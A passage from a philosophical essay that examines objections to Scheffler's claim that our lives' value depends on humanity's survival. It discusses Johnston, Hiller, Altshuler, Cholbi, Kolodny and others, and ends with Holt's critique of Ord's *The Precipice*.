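So Scheffler does seem to care what kind of future humanity has. But Johnston's argument depends on an all-or-nothing condition, that nobody can live a value-laden life without successors who also live one, and Scheffler is not committed to that. He expects friendship and relief from pain to go on mattering even in an infertile world. The best evidence for Johnston's reading is Scheffler's remark that, without a future for humanity, we could not hold on securely to the notion of anything mattering at all. That claim is much stronger than the afterlife conjecture supports, and Scheffler would do better to give it up.

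John Danaher, in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, rejects what he calls the "transference principle" in Johnston's argument, that a lack of value in one generation passes back to all earlier ones. He follows Kauppinen in thinking that a cure for cancer would be valuable if it helped, say, ten future generations, even if humanity then ended. Danaher suggests that the value of our lives depends only partly on the next generation, so extinction does less damage to the value of earlier generations' lives. He accepts that the last generation's lives would lack much of their meaning, and that the generation before would not do much better.

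To see how this could work, suppose each generation has one unit of value that does not depend on the future, plus half the value of the generation after it. The last generation then has 1 unit, the one before has 1.5, the one before that has 1.75, and earlier generations approach 2. Without the unit that does not depend on the future, the last generation has nothing, so every earlier generation has nothing too. Danaher's reply therefore works only if some things are valuable whether or not anyone comes later. His own example relies on this, since the cure's value comes from relieving the suffering of the people it reaches.

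### Joy, courage and the last generation

Johnston thinks that joy is valuable whatever happens later. He lists eating, drinking, conversation, making love, raising children, games, music and stories, and says that enjoying them is a proper response to something good. He also sees value in helping people in distress now and in being thankful for what humanity has already had. Johnston thinks Alvy's trouble is that he is neurotically joyless, and that the doctor who told him to enjoy himself was right.

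Scheffler suspects that even an excellent meal might be less rewarding for the last generation. But if the food is as good and the company as pleasant, it is not clear what would justify enjoying it less. Johnston grants that horror at humanity's end would mute people's joy without making joy the wrong response. Such joy does refute the idea that nothing would matter if humanity had no future, but Johnston goes too far in saying that it also refutes the weaker claim. Scheffler's conjecture covers many of our activities, not all of them, and Johnston himself says that many of our long-term plans and commitments presuppose that humanity will continue.

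Callard, writing during the coronavirus pandemic, is less confident that joy would be enough. She is drawn to Scheffler's prediction but says that he "had better be wrong", because there will certainly be a last generation. She fears that if we expect people in the distant future to be depressed, they can no longer give meaning to the lives of people in the nearer future, and so on back through the generations until we despair too. She compares this to a food shortage that begins when people think others are about to stockpile. Unlike Johnston's argument, hers is about what people expect, so it has little force while hardly anyone thinks about the last generation. She believes the crisis will deepen as the end approaches.

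She answers that the last people will have to be better and braver than we are, and she thinks the humanities should help prepare them. Her model is the passengers on United Airlines Flight 93, who attacked their hijackers on 11 September 2001 although they could expect to die. But she notes that the passengers were saving other people, and she does not know what the last generation could care about as passionately.

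Part of Callard's difficulty comes from imagining so little time. She observes that nobody would take up the violin hours before dying, but the youngest people in an infertile world might have seventy years left, enough time to learn the violin and play it for others. For most of those years they would also have one another to look after. Her question is much harder to answer for the last few survivors, who would have hardly anyone left to play for or help.

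## Does humanity's survival matter to us more than our own?

Scheffler predicts that the last generation would lose heart in a way that people facing their own deaths do not. He concludes from this that humanity's survival matters more to us, in a specific sense, than our own. A critic can accept the prediction and still reject the conclusion.

Srinivasan raises the obvious doubt that concern for humankind in general surely can't outweigh "the forces of self-love and tribalism". On this view, we really want ourselves and the people we love to survive, and an earth that carries on without us looks like a poor substitute. She then introduces Scheffler's thought experiments about the asteroid and the infertile world as his attempt to persuade us otherwise.

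Scheffler expects the doubt that if humanity's survival mattered so much to us, we would have noticed. He thinks we wrongly compare our feelings about our own deaths, which we fully expect, with our feelings about humanity's survival, which we take for granted. He thinks we should instead ask how we would feel if we were as sure that humanity would soon end as we are that we will die. This explains well how we could overlook something important. Someone who has never gone thirsty may not realise how much she depends on water, but it would be odd to say that water matters more to her than her children do.

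### Depending on something and caring about it

Johnston makes this point in Boston Review with the example of the Big Bang. Nobody could value anything if it had not happened, but he argues that it would be absurd to conclude that it matters more to us than the things we value, since it matters only because other things depend on it.

Scheffler had tried to answer this objection in his first lecture. He imagines a mineral deficiency that makes us lose confidence in everything we do, and he agrees that the mineral would not matter more to us than our own lives. But he sees two differences. We care about humanity's survival for its own sake, which isn't true of the mineral. We would also see humanity's end as a reason for other things to matter less, while a mineral deficiency would only cause them to matter less.

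These differences don't settle whether humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. An actor rehearsing a play would see the theatre's closure as a reason to stop, and he may also love the theatre for its own sake, but it need not matter more to him than his life. Johnston asks how much future strangers matter to us apart from anything that depends on them, and how this compares with the value we place on our friends and families, but the thought experiments don't measure that.

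Scheffler can limit the comparison to his "very specific sense", which is only about dependence. It then follows almost immediately from the afterlife conjecture. But it no longer conflicts with what Srinivasan's doubter believes, since she could depend on future people in this way and still love her family far more.

### Why we are calm about death

Scheffler relies on the contrast between our horror at the infertile world and our calm about the fact that everyone now alive will die. Johnston explains the calm differently. He argues that we have learned to love people as mortals, whose lives follow the course his Irish grandmother called "hatching, matching, and dispatching". When someone dies in old age, we have already partly allowed for her death in the way we care about her. We don't think of the species as having a familiar span, so its end is a different sort of catastrophe. On his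 account, the contrast therefore doesn't show that we care more about strangers.

Roman Altshuler argues similarly in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*. The asteroid threatens imminent destruction, so we should compare it with the news that you will die soon, which does wreck many people's plans. We also start out confident that humanity will continue, so the closest counterpart would be people who grew up immortal and then learned that they would die. Scheffler grants that such a discovery would have a dramatic effect. We can hardly guess what these people's projects would have been, but an immortal who had set out to record the death of every star would certainly have to give up.

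Altshuler argues that knowing we will die doesn't undermine our projects, because we chose them as mortals. We can't do much in one lifetime, so it makes sense to join in work that others will finish. He infers that we can say humanity's future matters to us, but not that it matters more than our own survival, because we have never planned our lives around surviving.

Scheffler could answer that he is describing people as they are, however they came to be that way. The asymmetry between the two prospects would still be real. But a woman blind from birth who learns that she is going deaf may be devastated, although her blindness never devastated her. Her reaction reflects how she has built her life, and she might still choose sight if she could have only one of the two senses.

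### Making people choose

It seems natural to find out which of two things someone values more by making her choose between them. Johnston imagines that everyone you care about is in a prison that bombs will destroy in sixty minutes. If you save them, they will live out normal lives, but a doomsday device will wipe out humanity after the last of them dies.

Johnston sees a flaw in this test. Future people would vastly outnumber your friends, so even a little general benevolence might tip the choice in their favour. He therefore imagines that you belong to a tribe that makes up half of humanity and has become infertile. If the tribe perishes now, the other half will restore the population within four generations, and humanity will last three generations more. He asks whether you would give up everyone you know for those extra generations. He does not know what he would do, but he knows tribalists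 who would find the loss of their tribe more demoralising than the later end of humanity. He concludes that imaginary cases stop being useful just when we have matched them properly.

Scheffler offers a forced choice, and Kolodny's variant removes the loneliness from it but brings back a problem that the infertile world was meant to solve. If humanity perishes when you die, so do your children and your younger friends, and you might accept an earlier death for their sake alone. A better variant would suppose that your long life would make everyone else infertile without killing anyone. Many people would probably still choose to die sooner. But people also give up their lives to save a single stranger, and this need not mean that the stranger's survival makes their own lives worthwhile.

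### Hiller's missing case

Hiller has a more formal objection. People in *The Children of Men* face two losses, since they will die and nobody will come after them. He separates the two losses by imagining that the present generation could live for as long as we expect humanity to last. This gives four possible worlds.

| | New generations keep coming | No new generations |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive die as usual | Our world: we stay calm | The infertile world: a catastrophe |
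| People now alive live on indefinitely | Both kinds of survival | The missing case |

Scheffler considers only the top row in any detail. Moving from our world to the infertile one is a catastrophe, but we don't survive indefinitely in either world, so we can't tell from this comparison whether losing humanity's survival is worse than losing our own.

Hiller compares the situation to a desert trek with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples does little harm as long as you have the oranges, but if you then lose the oranges, you die. This doesn't show that the oranges were more valuable, since you could have lost them first and reached the opposite conclusion.

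He also gives illustrative numbers. Suppose we value the world with both kinds of survival at 11,000, our own world at 10,000 and the infertile world at 100. We then seem to lose 1,000 through our mortality and 9,900 through the loss of future people. But if the missing case is worth 10,500, then starting from the world with both kinds of survival, we would lose only 500 by giving up future people and 1,000 by giving up our own survival. If the missing case is worth 5,000 instead, we would lose 6,000 by giving up future people, and Scheffler's ranking is correct. The ranking therefore depends on the value of the missing case, which Scheffler's scenarios don't provide.

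Hiller suspects that most people would prefer the missing case to our own world, though he admits this is an armchair guess and would like someone to study it. Such a preference would be hard to interpret. People might choose that world out of kindness to the billions who would otherwise die, which is the problem Johnston found with the prison. Humanity also has a long future in the missing case, because the people now alive are its future, so cancer research would still help patients and traditions would still have people to carry them on. Someone could therefore prefer that world and still agree with Scheffler that we need humanity to survive.

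Scheffler comes close to Hiller's point in discussing religious believers. He allows that a secure value-laden life may require belief in either a personal or a collective afterlife. If so, each can substitute for the other, as the apples and oranges do. He adds that even believers would lose interest in projects like curing cancer, so the substitution may be incomplete. He still finds it remarkable that extinction is a greater threat to nonbelievers than their own deaths, given that they want to live on and don't expect to. This may be less remarkable if they have already lost the security of a personal afterlife and are relying on the collective one.

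### Is the concern selfish?

Scheffler presents his argument as revealing the limits of our egoism. According to Johnston, Wolf and Frankfurt object in their commentaries that Scheffler has found self-regarding reasons to want humanity to survive, because each of us would suffer a kind of personal collapse if humanity were about to end. Johnston adds that such reasons may not extend far into the future. If I need humanity to last only a few generations after my death, I can accept a terrible climate in later centuries, and protecting the people who live then will still take ordinary benevolence.

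Scheffler replies that the word "egoism" matters little to his argument. He finds it remarkable that we are so vulnerable to what happens to our species, even apart from our ties to particular people. His reply is reasonable, since his main point was about dependence, not altruism. But he could also have defended the word. The end of humanity would spoil a cancer researcher's life because she already cares about patients she'll never meet, and a purely selfish person would have much less to lose.

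Hiller tests this defence with an old story about Abraham Lincoln, who stopped his coach to rescue some struggling pigs and then called the act selfish, because leaving them would have bothered him all day. The philosopher Joel Feinberg answered that it would not have bothered Lincoln unless he cared about the pigs. Hiller asks us to suppose that Lincoln would happily take a pill to get rid of the feeling, which would make it doubtful that he really valued the pigs. Scheffler's imaginary drug does not help here, because it gives people a false belief that humanity will survive and leaves their concern for humanity untouched. We would need to know whether people in an infertile world would want to stop caring. Perhaps they wouldn't, since mourners don't usually want a pill that would make them indifferent to the dead.

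Frankfurt also doubts that the desire for humanity to continue is altruistic. According to Cottingham's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Frankfurt suggests that the desire may be little more than a product of natural selection. But an evolutionary origin doesn't make a desire selfish. Scheffler makes a similar point about parental love, which is still love even if evolution explains it.

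Altshuler argues for a more thorough egoism. People want to leave traces that express who they were, such as children, books or the memories of friends. He combines this with Parfit's view that survival is a matter of degree. After Parfit's death, some people would remember him and others would have thoughts influenced by his. On this view, we survive a little by leaving traces in other minds, so we need other people to survive in this way. Scheffler says that the collective afterlife offers no prospect of personal survival, but Altshuler thinks it matters to us largely because it does offer one. Even if Parfit is wrong about what survival is, the wish to survive could still explain our concern for the collective afterlife.

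This is plausible for novelists and philosophers, but less so for many of the people in Scheffler's examples. An engineer who works on earthquake safety may expect nobody to remember her, and would be just as pleased if a colleague's design saved the city. Most traces also fade within a few generations, while we seem to want humanity to go on for longer than that. Altshuler allows that we may have other reasons to value the future, and that the idea of surviving through others might lose its power if we recognised it for what it was.

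### Attachment, and four features of valuing

Metz agrees with Scheffler's conclusion but rejects his reason for it. As Metz reads him, Scheffler holds that our lives get much of their meaning from contributing to the good of future people. Many commentators have objected that we could contribute to the good of people already alive instead. Metz avoids this objection by appealing to attachment. You can be attached to something without doing anything for it. A grandfather may be attached to a granddaughter who lives abroad and needs nothing from him, and helping his neighbours would not make up for losing her.

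This improves on Scheffler by offering what Johnston asked for, a value that humanity has for us apart from the projects that depend on it. But it doesn't complete the comparison, because attachment to humanity could make up a large part of the meaning in our lives and attachment to our own families could still make up a larger part.

Scheffler also draws general conclusions about what it is to value things. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, lists four: we care about more than experiences, we care about more than producing the best consequences, we want to preserve what we value, and we want what Scheffler calls a "personalized" relation to the future. He means that we like to imagine the future as a place where we would still be at home, "more like a party one had to leave early". Cholbi argues that someone who had none of these attitudes could have equally good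 reason to hope that humanity survives.

Someone who thought only experiences matter could still be distressed by what the last generation would go through. Cholbi adds that their deaths would deprive them of further good experiences. This point applies better to the asteroid scenario than to the infertile world, where nobody dies earlier than usual. If robots kept the infertile world's last generation comfortable, there would be little to pity them for except their distress that humanity was ending, and Scheffler would ask why that distressed them.

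Cholbi is more convincing about consequences, because our first reactions to the asteroid aren't all of our thinking. Suppose environmental damage was making the population collapse, and we could save humanity only by creating generations whose lives were barely worth living. Any sensible person would consider their misery when deciding what to do.

Cholbi doubts that valuing something always involves wanting to preserve it, since childhood is valuable and nobody should want to remain a child. On feeling at home in the future, he borrows Galen Strawson's distinction between people who see their lives as stories and "Episodics", who have little sense that their present self existed in the past or will exist later. An Episodic has no life story for later generations to continue, but she can want humanity to last simply because more good things will happen if it does. He finds her hope less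 egoistic than that of someone who needs successors to complete his own story.

Cholbi acknowledges that Scheffler says only that our reactions "support" or "suggest" these features, and thinks Scheffler seems to backtrack on some of them in his reply to Shiffrin. The objection barely weakens the hope that humanity survives, which needs fewer assumptions than Scheffler made. But an Episodic who hopes for more good in the world can value her own life today even if there will be no future people, so her hope does not support the comparative claim.

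### Would living forever be any better?

Scheffler's lecture on immortality also bears on the comparison, because if an endless life would be worthless to us, our own indefinite survival compares poorly with humanity's, and Hiller's missing case looks much less attractive. Scheffler gives three main reasons for thinking that we need to die: we understand a life as having stages, we value things partly because we risk losing them, and we have to decide what matters because our time is short.

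Kolodny questions all three in his commentary. According to a 2014 blog summary, he replies that an endless life could have endlessly many stages, that immortals could still suffer injury and loss, and that time isn't the only thing that can be scarce. Immortals would also face deadlines. An immortal who misses her daughter's wedding can't attend it a thousand years later, and she could regret it forever. Altshuler's observer of dying stars also faces deadlines, since he can't watch a star die after it is gone. Kolodny thinks Scheffler may at best have shown that immortals need not have human values.

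This seems right, and it leaves Scheffler with a narrower conclusion. Many of our present values might not survive if we became immortal, but we might acquire others. Kolodny also notes that we can wish for a little more life without wishing for an endless one, which is close to the choice Nagel said he would make every week.

Scheffler argues separately that we need successors and that we need to be mortal, and a reader who agrees with Kolodny about mortality can still accept the argument about successors. The dust jacket's slogan that "we ourselves should die and others should live", one of the lines that Belshaw quoted as misleading, wrongly suggests that Scheffler thinks other people can survive only if we die.

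### Holt's use of Scheffler against Ord

Jim Holt drew on Scheffler in his February 2021 review of *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in The New York Review of Books. Ord argues that protecting humanity's long-term future could well be our most important duty, because of the happiness and achievements that future might contain. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six. Holt admires the book but thinks Ord does not adequately explain why people alive today should care about the distant future, or how much they should sacrifice for it.

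He illustrates the second problem with some arithmetic that treats every century of civilisation as equally valuable. If the risk stays at one in six per century, humanity can expect to last six centuries. Permanently halving the risk would raise that to twelve. Removing every risk that we ourselves create would leave only natural ones, at about one in 10,000 per century, and humanity could expect to last 10,000 centuries. The safer we become, the more we gain from further safety, so Holt fears that Ord's reasoning would make us "moral slaves" to the future.

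The calculation depends heavily on the risk being halved permanently. If our efforts halved it for this century only, and it then returned to one in six, the expected future would rise from six centuries to six and a half. Even removing this century's risk altogether would add just one century. That is still worth a great deal, but it doesn't obviously demand unlimited sacrifice.

Holt takes his alternative from Scheffler. He argues that we should care about humanity's future because our ability to lead purposeful lives depends on it, and that we should sacrifice enough to give our present values a reasonable hope of being realised. After that, in his view, the responsibility passes to our successors. He needs only Scheffler's claim that we depend on future people, so he could accept everything Johnston and Hiller say against the comparison between humanity's survival and our own.

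This explains why we should protect future people better than it explains how much we should sacrifice for them. Our dependence on them is an extra reason to protect them, so it can't reduce our obligations. If Ord is right about the value of the distant future, we still have his reasons to make large sacrifices for it. To set a limit, Holt has to show that those reasons are weaker than Ord thinks, or that we can't be obliged to sacrifice so much. He does suggest that a moral theory with unlimited demands is probably mistaken, but that argument doesn't depend on Scheffler. We also can't always leave later dangers to our successors, because some dangers may be preventable only now.
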